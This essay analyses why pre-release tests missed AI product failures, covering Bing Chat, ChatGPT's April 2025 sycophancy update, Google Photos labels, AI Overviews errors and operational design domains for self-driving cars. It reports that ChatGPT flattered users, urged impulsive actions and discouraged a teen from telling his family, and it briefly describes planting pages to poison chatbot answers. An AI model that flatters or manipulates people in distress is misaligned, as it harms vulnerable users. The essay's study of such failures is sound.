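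The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training (Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*). If the report is right, someone who knew the model well expected trouble. The report would be stronger evidence if it had appeared before the failure, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI mentioned long conversations in particular.

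Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Lab testing could not have shown some of what the preview revealed, such as how many people would talk to a search engine for two hours, but it could have found the failure itself. Roose found it in one evening and O'Brien in a single conversation, and neither had inside knowledge of the system. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, acknowledged in the NPR story that a company which tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to a faster competitor, but he still thought Microsoft's release was irresponsible. Microsoft could have paid a few dozen testers to each keep one conversation going for two hours and get annoyed, which would have delayed the release by perhaps a week.

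## ChatGPT, 2025: personal conversations that the tests did not measure

Microsoft's testers could have found Bing's fault by talking to it for longer, but OpenAI missed a fault in ChatGPT in April 2025 even after letting a sample of real users try the new version in their normal conversations. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released this update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model, to everyone. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised everything they said. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that when a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

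Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reported that, besides complimenting users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

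### What the tests counted

OpenAI tested updates to ChatGPT in several ways. In offline evaluations, it ran the model on prepared prompts and scored its mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Expert testers also talked to the model, which staff called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users, with some questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between paired answers, and usage.

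Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

An A/B test draws its inputs from real use, so in the car-park arithmetic p_k is close to q_k for every kind of input. OpenAI mismeasured f_k, the failure rate, because none of its tests before release counted flattery as a failure, and the A/B test recorded a success whenever a user liked a flattering answer. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but neither had led to a test that an update had to pass.

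The update had also made flattery more likely. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more common. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

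As an invented example, suppose that training scores two answers to someone with a poor business plan. The honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for expected thumbs-up ratings, while the flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a tenth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Training favors the flattering answer whenever the ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

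The A/B test could hardly correct this, because it used the same kind of evidence. A model trained to earn thumbs-up tends to do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice is bad. The test also missed long-term effects. A user told that a bad plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up today and lose money on it next year. In its first account, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

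### The testers who objected

Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but its other results were good. OpenAI went with those results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

It is less clear how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI's post, its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never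 reached the formal review, but they differ on whether OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before release or had only a feeling that something was wrong.

The decision had some justification, because a few people's unease is weak evidence against the measured preferences of a much larger group. OpenAI also hasn't published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out fine. But it could have checked the testers' impression, probably within days, by writing a hundred bad business ideas, giving them to the old and new versions, and counting how often each version approved. Anthropic, a competitor, had already built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

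### Personal advice

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn’t see as much even a year ago". So the inputs had also changed somewhat. Flattery does little damage when it is about a poem, but it is dangerous when someone is deciding whether to trust their family or whether a delusion is real.

OpenAI had seen this kind of use before and had reason to expect it, though it may be right that the scale was new. In 2020 its staff were already debating Replika, an app built on OpenAI's technology whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users from chatbots trained to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT had 981 people use ChatGPT daily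 for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may simply use it more. In March 2025, weeks before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was getting emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

Restoring the earlier version removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form in place. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and one of them was the March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

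### Safeguards that weaken

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, described a second weakness. ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress worked best in short exchanges, and in long ones "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, then, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. Bing Chat had drifted in a similar way, though the stakes were far lower.

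That month the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. His conversations with ChatGPT about suicide had begun in March, so the April update cannot be the whole explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Reporters can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have fallen ill anyway.

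More suits followed, and in February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product and that design choices favouring emotional intimacy over safety are defects.

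Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states accuse the company of releasing models with too little safety testing, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it meant to make users dependent. OpenAI's account of April 2025 describes the flattery as an accident of training. HH's success at bringing users back is consistent with either explanation. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and age-specific protections (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company asks the public to reserve judgment on the private suits because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. If the cases reach trial, the testers' messages about HH may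 become public.

### How common these conversations are

OpenAI published its first estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users (1.2 million people) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% (560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. The company warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change substantially.

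If the rates were similar in April, an A/B test with 100,000 users would have included about 150 people who showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. An overall approval score would have hidden this group, because even if all 150 had stopped approving of the new version, the score would have fallen by only 0.15 percentage points. Some of them might well have clicked thumbs-up on an answer that was bad for them.

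The same post compared how the versions of GPT-5 released that August and October handled deliberately difficult conversations. An automated grader measured how often each version followed OpenAI's rules.

| Subject of the conversations | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

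Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement than the automated scores showed, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the clinicians used a different baseline model, but I would not take the automated scores as a measure of how patients would fare.

 

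OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that month, also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but she told the New York Times that it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

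### Whether the promised changes worked

After the April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

The evidence is best for the first promise. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B result is more convincing because it comes from real conversations, though OpenAI made both measurements. Less flattery did not make the model safe for people in distress. The August version of GPT-5 had this training and still scored 27% on the test about psychosis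 and mania.

OpenAI has since changed how it tests long conversations. In older tests, the model wrote one reply to a fixed dialogue. Now a program plays a distressed user and responds to whatever the model says, and a grader checks each of the model's replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but does not give the starting rate. ChatGPT can now use short safety notes from a user's earlier chats, since warning signs may be spread over several of them.

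OpenAI's August safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares a new ChatGPT model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the version it replaced. On fixed self-harm conversations, the two models scored almost the same, 0.934 and 0.937. In the new simulated conversations, the share of replies that followed policy fell from 0.967 to 0.901, so violations tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released Sol anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments with users.

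This resembles the decision of April 2025, when good results from users also outweighed a warning. The online evidence was better this time because OpenAI looked specifically for bad responses about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Sol also did better on the simulated test than every version listed from before June 2026. But online experiments can easily miss a change in how often such rare responses occur. Suppose that 1% of replies to messages with signs of suicidal thinking are bad, and a new model triples that rate. OpenAI estimates that such messages are 0.05% of the total, so 100,000 messages would include about 50 of them. The expected number of bad replies would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. The report does not give the size of the experiments.

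The August report has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may still measure it internally. Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in *GPT 5.5* that an earlier model's mental-health scores measured only whether the model violated policy, and a reply can obey the policy while flattering the user. OpenAI's main posts on sensitive conversations since then do not mention early testing by volunteers. The company said it would keep monitoring Sol and investigate why its simulated conversations and online experiments had given different results.

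## Google Photos and AI Overviews: fixes that block the trigger

After an update made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI restored an older model, which changed ChatGPT's answers on every subject. Google has sometimes made much narrower repairs, blocking the word or search that triggered the failure. Outsiders later checked which problems remained after such repairs to Google Photos and AI Overviews.

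### The gorilla label

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which sorted users' pictures by recognising the people, places and objects in them. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, posted on Twitter that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google apologised, stopped applying the label and promised longer-term work, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. It said it had trained the app on too few photos of Black people. If the test photos came from the same collection, they also included too few Black people. The input was foreseeable, since some of the app's users were certain to be Black.

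In 2018 WIRED tested Google Photos with 40,000 images containing animals (AI Incident Database). Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, while "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked (Đuđić Kalinin, *There, I fixed it*). Google confirmed that it had blocked the four words. The app could evidently still recognise some monkeys, because users could find them by leaving "monkey" out of the search (Trusted Reviews, *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier*).

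The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Two of those primate searches had worked in 2018, so Google had apparently widened the block. Google told the newspaper that it had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app couldn't find most primates either.

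Removing a label prevents that mislabelling in every photo, but it doesn't make the software better at recognising people. In 2020 the research group AlgorithmWatch found a similar problem in Google Vision, the company's image-labelling service for other developers. It labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", and the same hand under a light overlay "tool". Google then applied the "gun" label only when the software's confidence score was high. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril describes a later test in which darkening cartoon characters' skin was usually enough to make the service label a person as an animal. He cautions that nobody can identify the exact causes without an independent audit.

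Google has since let people search their photos in everyday language and offered some of them a conversational search that uses its Gemini model. Google's announcement, *Improved search in Google Photos*, does not mention the blocked words. The newspaper's 2023 test appears to be the latest published one.

### Glue and rocks

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, a search for "cheese not sticking to pizza" returned advice to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce". Digital Trends traced the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another overview recommended eating one to three rocks a day. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed that result and traced it to the satirical newspaper The Onion.

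Google's *AI Overviews*, a post published soon afterwards, explains that Google's ranking system finds relevant pages and the model writes a summary that should contain only what the top results support. This guards against claims the model makes up, but not against false claims in the top results. Hardly any serious pages addressed "How many rocks should I eat?", a situation that Google called a "data void". A geological software company had republished the satire on its website, where it may have looked like serious geology. The overview summarised the page accurately and linked to it.

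Google said that it had tested the feature extensively, with red teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on a share of live traffic. Practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries would have missed the question. Google also complained of "nonsensical" searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and of many faked screenshots. That defence is fair for the question about rocks but not for the answer about glue, since people whose cheese slides off their pizza do search for help. There is plenty of serious cooking advice, but in that case the system had failed to recognise a joke.

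The only error rate in the post is for content policy violations, which Google found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. The policy covers harmful and obscene material, so an answer can be wrong without violating it. The rate also counts each unique query once, no matter how many people searched for it. On accuracy, Google said only that overviews were on a par with featured snippets, the passages it already quoted at the top of some results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) checked 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care and found that the two features contradicted each other in 33% of the cases where both appeared.

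Google could have foreseen data voids, because it was already warning users about them. Robertson and Williams (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million search queries from social media and, in searches starting in October 2023, found warning banners on about 1% of the results. Some banners warned of low-quality results, but Google applied these inconsistently, and the researchers estimated that there were 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as low-quality banners. Google could also have foreseen pranks. In 2005, pranksters made a search for "miserable failure" lead to George W. Bush's official biography (Roytburg, 2024, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*).

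### What still failed

Google announced more than a dozen improvements. It built better detection of nonsensical queries, limited its use of satire and users' posts, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search. It wrote that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one".

Google had also stopped showing overviews for the searches that led to the glue advice. In June a developer, Colin McMillen, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an overview that again recommended glue. According to 9to5Google, the source was news coverage of the original mistake.

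In April 2025, users found that typing an invented saying followed by "meaning" into Google could produce a confident explanation. Google's overview said "You can't lick a badger twice" meant that you can't trick the same person twice (Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*). Willison (2025) made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got an explanation of that too. These failures belong to the same class as those of 2024 if the cause then was that the system answered even when it had found nothing reliable, in which case Google's detector for nonsensical queries missed them. If the system failed in 2024 because it treated jokes as fact, the sayings are a new problem, since no joke page was involved.

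In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that the values depend on age, sex and other factors. Google removed the overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a similar question. Reworded searches such as "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced overviews at first (Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*). Storyboard18 reported that these searches stopped producing overviews some hours after The Guardian published them. Google may have made a broader repair, or it may have just blocked the published phrases. Google said that its clinicians had found many of the disputed answers accurate.

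Overall accuracy seems to be improving. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches for The New York Times, using a standard set of factual questions. It found that 85% of overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that Oumi used an AI model to check the answers and that the questions were chosen to be difficult. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches.

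Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used 55,393 real searches from Google's lists of trending queries. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true, because for most of them the text the researchers could retrieve did not address the point. Claims that cited more credible sources were not much more faithful to them, so choosing better pages would not by itself solve this problem.

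Neither measurement covers the kind of search that failed in 2024, since trending queries are popular and a factual quiz has known answers. The closest evidence is an experiment on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found or created 56 data voids, published one page in each, and asked the chatbots about the subject. The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers. The experiment did not include AI Overviews, but a similar method worked on them in February 2026, when the BBC columnist Thomas Germain published a page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within about a day, AI Overviews were presenting the claim as fact (Schneier, 2026, *Poisoning AI Training Data*).

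False premises may cause less trouble when a subject is in the news, because serious reporting on it is easy to find. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes questions such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and concludes that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The research in Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam's *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026) is less reassuring about overviews.

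### Kinds of fix

A developer whose product has failed in public can choose among several repairs, listed here roughly from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Fix | What it covers | What it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a word or query | The listed wording | Legitimate uses of that wording | Liver-test searches; the topics that Microsoft blocked in Zo |
| Filter the output | Bad answers that the filter recognises, whatever the input | Good answers that look like bad ones | Google Vision's certainty threshold for "gun" |
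| Restrict the product | A whole category of use, including inputs nobody has tried | Every good answer in that category | No overviews for hard news; Bing's turn cap |
| Add training examples | Inputs that resemble the examples closely enough | Data collection, retraining and possible new faults | More photos of dark-skinned people |
| Change the design | The whole failure class, if the diagnosis is right | The most time and money, and often some useful answers | An overview that appears only when several reliable pages agree |

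In the car-park arithmetic, a block or restriction reduces the share of risky inputs that reach the system (q_k), while training and redesign reduce the rate at which the system fails on them (f_k). A filter catches some failures before the user sees them but changes neither quantity. The order of these fixes is only approximate, because fifty new training photos might well achieve less than a good filter. Google's 2024 repairs combined restrictions on some searches with a modest redesign of how the system treated satire and forum posts.

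### Testing a fix with sibling inputs

*Sibling inputs*, which share the suspected cause of the failure but not the wording of the trigger, are a better test of a repair than the trigger itself. If testers only repeat the trigger, even a fix that blocks only the trigger will pass.

1. Write down the suspected cause in one sentence.
2. Ask someone who is not working on the fix to write inputs that share the cause but look different.
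3. Give the engineers some of these and hold out the rest.
4. Run the held-out inputs before and after the fix, several times each, and compare the failure rates.
5. Run ordinary inputs too, to see what the fix costs.

As an invented example, suppose a company concludes that its system gave the rocks answer because it relies on jokes when it finds no serious page. A colleague writes 300 questions of this kind, such as how much sand a runner should eat or which paint keeps a salad fresh. The colleague gives the engineers 100 of them and keeps the other 200 hidden. Before any repair, the system fails on 60% of the questions in each set.

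The first proposed fix blocks the wording of the trigger and of the 100 questions that the engineers have seen. Failures on those fall to zero, but failures on the hidden questions fall only from 120 to 114, or from 60% to 57%. That small drop could be chance, since identical searches can produce different overviews seconds apart. The second fix shows an overview only if two independent, serious pages support it, and failures on the hidden questions drop to 18, or 9%.

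The second fix also removes some good overviews. Suppose the old system gave good overviews for 900 of 1,000 ordinary searches, and the new one gives 882. If one search in 10,000 is risky, then in a million searches the second fix prevents 51 bad answers and loses about 18,000 good ones, roughly 350 for each failure it prevents. That loss is hard to justify when the bad answer is advice about eating rocks, which few people would follow, and much easier to justify when it is advice about drug doses. Users who lose an overview still have the ordinary search results.

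Outsiders can run a rough version of this test without access to the system, as The Guardian did with "lft reference range". Once they publish a variant of the original input, the company can block it, so the next test needs new variants. Invented sayings are convenient because anyone can make up another in seconds.

### When a narrow fix is right

A developer can block a word within hours, while collecting photos and retraining a model may take months, so in June 2015 Google had good reason to remove the label while it looked for the cause. Blocking a query can also be sensible while experts still disagree about whether the answer was wrong, as they did over the liver tests. People who made the blocked searches lost little. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) found that they saw excerpts from ordinary results instead of an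 AI Overview.

A permanent block is sometimes the better choice even after the system has improved. Suppose that people upload a billion photos of Black people in a year and the software mistakes only one in ten million for a gorilla. That would be an excellent error rate for image recognition, but the software would still insult about a hundred people. The block prevents all of those insults, and the drawback is that some zoo visitors have to scroll through their photos to find the gorillas.

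Blocking a trigger removes the visible failures and, with them, much of the pressure to find the cause. A company can then keep repairing one trigger after another, as Waymo did through repeated recalls. Because the gorilla label never appears, nobody outside Google can tell whether the software still makes the mistake. Google could have kept the label off and tested the recognition privately on new photos each year. It may have done so, but in 2023 it explained its decision only with a judgement about benefit and harm, and gave no error rate.

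## Operational design domains: writing down which conditions a system may meet

Google restricted AI Overviews after some searches had gone wrong, but engineers who build self-driving vehicles try to set restrictions before release. They write down a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may drive itself, and try to stop it from driving itself in any others. If a robotaxi's ODD excludes snow, and the restriction is reliably enforced, the developer needs to test whether the robotaxi stops when it snows, but not how well it drives in snow.

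The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an engineering standard that also sets the levels of driving automation. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)*, 2023). These conditions can restrict place, time of day and environment, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent.

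The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) gives developers a shared list of attributes in three groups. *Scenery* covers things that stay in place, such as road types, junctions, road surfaces and temporary structures. A traffic light counts as scenery even though it changes colour. *Environmental conditions* include weather, particles in the air, light and data connections. *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

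### A sample domain

A very short ODD for an imaginary robotaxi in a small town might look like this.

| Group | Permitted conditions |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less; no roadworks |
| Environment | Daylight; at most 5 mm of rain an hour; visibility of at least 200 m; no snow or ice on the road; a mobile-data connection |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians; the robotaxi's own speed at most 50 km/h |

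On a drizzly morning, a robotaxi follows a cyclist along a mapped street. This scene is inside the robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) because it meets every condition. At eleven that night, the same street is outside the ODD because it is dark. The next afternoon, the sun is out after a storm, but brown water covers twenty metres of the road. Whoever wrote the ODD set a limit on rainfall but forgot about standing water. Read literally, the ODD allows the robotaxi to drive on, but nobody designed it to drive through floods, so it is unclear whether this scene is inside the ODD.

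An engineer working through the ISO list would have reached "road surface" and might then have thought of standing water. Vague wording can also make it unclear whether a scene is permitted. If the table permitted "good weather", two engineers could disagree about drizzle, so ISO calls for objective boundaries, such as a numerical limit on rainfall.

### What an ODD has to do

Developers use an ODD's attributes to build test scenes. ISO also recommends testing scenes outside the ODD, to check that nobody can use the system where it was never meant to work. Guidance from the University of York says the vehicle must also detect when the ODD's conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. It can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a *minimal risk condition*, for example by pulling over and stopping. If the developer can't show that the vehicle is safe enough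 within its ODD, the guidance suggests narrowing the ODD, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways.

An ODD helps only to the extent that someone or something detects when the system has left it. In the car-park example, snowy plates caused 500 failures per million uses. If the software recognised 90% of snowy plates as unreadable and called an attendant, the failures would drop to 50 per million, assuming that the plates it missed were no harder to read than the others, though they might well be.

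At Level 2, driver assistance, the driver must watch the road at all times and is usually the one who has to notice when the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), though some systems also check a few conditions themselves. A Level 3 system detects the exit itself and asks the driver to take over. A Level 4 robotaxi has to detect the exit and reach a safe state without a driver's help. According to SAE International, these roles depend on a system's design, not on how people behave. A driver who is reading messages in a Level 2 car is therefore still responsible for noticing fog. At that level an ODD may be no more than an instruction in a manual, and many drivers used Tesla's Autopilot on roads it was not intended for.

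Some conditions also change within minutes. At 50 km/h, a robotaxi covers about 800 metres a minute and can drive into fog before a weather service has reported it. It may also reach roadworks that began after its map was last updated. The vehicle therefore has to keep comparing its ODD with the conditions around it, but ISO 34503 explicitly excludes requirements for monitoring those conditions.

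### Too many combinations to test

Even a complete list of attributes would leave too many scenes to test. Ten attributes with five values each give 5^10 combinations, or about 9.8 million. At a minute per scene, one simulator would need more than 18 years to run them all, while a thousand simulators could finish in a week. With twenty attributes, a thousand simulators would need about 180,000 years. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every driving situation and proposes that tests cover the essential ones instead.

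*Pairwise testing* reduces the number of tests by choosing them so that every pair of values from different attributes, such as fog and a wet road, occurs together at least once. Ten attributes with five values each make 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 tests are needed, and a few dozen are usually enough. This works well for faults that depend on one or two conditions, as many software faults do.

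Pairwise testing can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet road and a white van. This example has 15,000 three-way combinations, and 50 tests can include at most 6,000 of them. Pairwise testing also ignores how common each combination is in actual use. Each value stands for a range, so a vehicle that copes with 2 mm of rain an hour may fail at 4 mm, even if both count as "light rain".

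Developers also use *scenario-based testing*, because whether a vehicle crashes in fog or on a wet road depends on what everyone on the road does. A scenario adds events and behaviour to the conditions in the ODD. A tester might start with "a car cuts in ahead", set ranges such as a gap of 5 to 30 metres, and then pick exact values to run. Testers can spend most of their effort on the dangerous end of each range and can take scenarios from crash reports. However, a library of past crashes lacks the kinds of crash that have not happened yet, and varying the gap between two cars will never produce a mattress falling off a roof rack.

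*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes adding probabilities to the operational design domain (ODD). This could help testers match the mix of conditions in actual use, but it would not help them find a condition missing from the ODD.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Omissions do less harm if the ODD treats anything unlisted as forbidden. The imaginary robotaxi's ODD could have required a dry or damp road, which would have excluded the flood even if nobody had thought of floods. But real scenes contain more features than anyone can list, and a vehicle that refused to drive past anything unlisted would stop for harmless things, such as a child in a costume. ISO concedes that an ODD "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" where a vehicle operates, so it calls for the vehicle to have fallback manoeuvres ready.

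Some researchers try to find the boundary with data or experiments, to rely less on an engineer's imagination. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) sets out a mathematical method for deriving an ODD from data alone. This method could exclude conditions that the data never contained, but only if they differ in some variable that was recorded. For example, the car-park company's summer data would have shown that freezing weather was new if the company had logged temperature, but not if it had logged only plate numbers and times.

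In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) search for the boundary by testing. A language-model agent generates test cases for a specialised model, records the results, and uses them to estimate where else the model is likely to fail. They demonstrated the method on models trained to read handwritten digits with some digits left out, and on a system that uses cameras to detect other aircraft. The digit experiment is a fair check of the method because the researchers knew which digits were missing, but it is also an easy one because there are only ten digits.

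### A car that refuses to engage

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, shows how a product can enforce its own ODD. In California it could operate only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph. The permit from the California DMV (2023) excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today* describes the checks in the German version. The car had to be on a divided highway that Mercedes had mapped, with another vehicle ahead to follow, and sensors in the wheel arches measured how wet the road was.

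The driver could not switch Drive Pilot on if any condition was unmet, according to 车轮新动态 (2026), in *奔驰EQS450L3自动驾驶何时开放*. When the system prompted the driver to take over, the driver had ten seconds to respond before the car slowed and stopped. At 40 mph a car travels about 180 metres in that time, so the system had to keep driving safely after it had detected a problem.

Mercedes is dropping Drive Pilot from new cars. It left the system out of the revised S-Class in January 2026. A spokesman quoted by Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, said that it offered customers too little benefit. American buyers had paid $2,500 a year for a system that worked mainly in daytime traffic jams. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes was also concerned about the difficulty of certifying it state by state, but still planned a Level 3 system for speeds up to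 81 mph. By November, 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) reported that the updated EQS had lost Drive Pilot too. Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, now intends to skip Level 3 and go directly to Level 4, with production cars after 2030.

BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved one in 2025. S&P Global (2026) concludes that early Level 3 systems work technically and attributes the withdrawals mostly to cost and weak demand.

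DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* explains that Drive Pilot's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can drive through a city from start to destination, but is a Level 2 system that the driver has to supervise throughout. Mercedes has in effect replaced a narrow domain that the car enforced with a much wider one in which the driver has to notice when something is wrong. This brings back the dependence on human attention that Drive Pilot had removed within its small domain, though it may be what customers want.

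### Whether a chatbot or agent can have one

A general-purpose chatbot receives a far wider range of inputs than any car. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains (ODDs) for such models too, with a new list of attributes to replace roads and weather. It argues that a general model has too many applications for anyone to evaluate its risks properly without an ODD.

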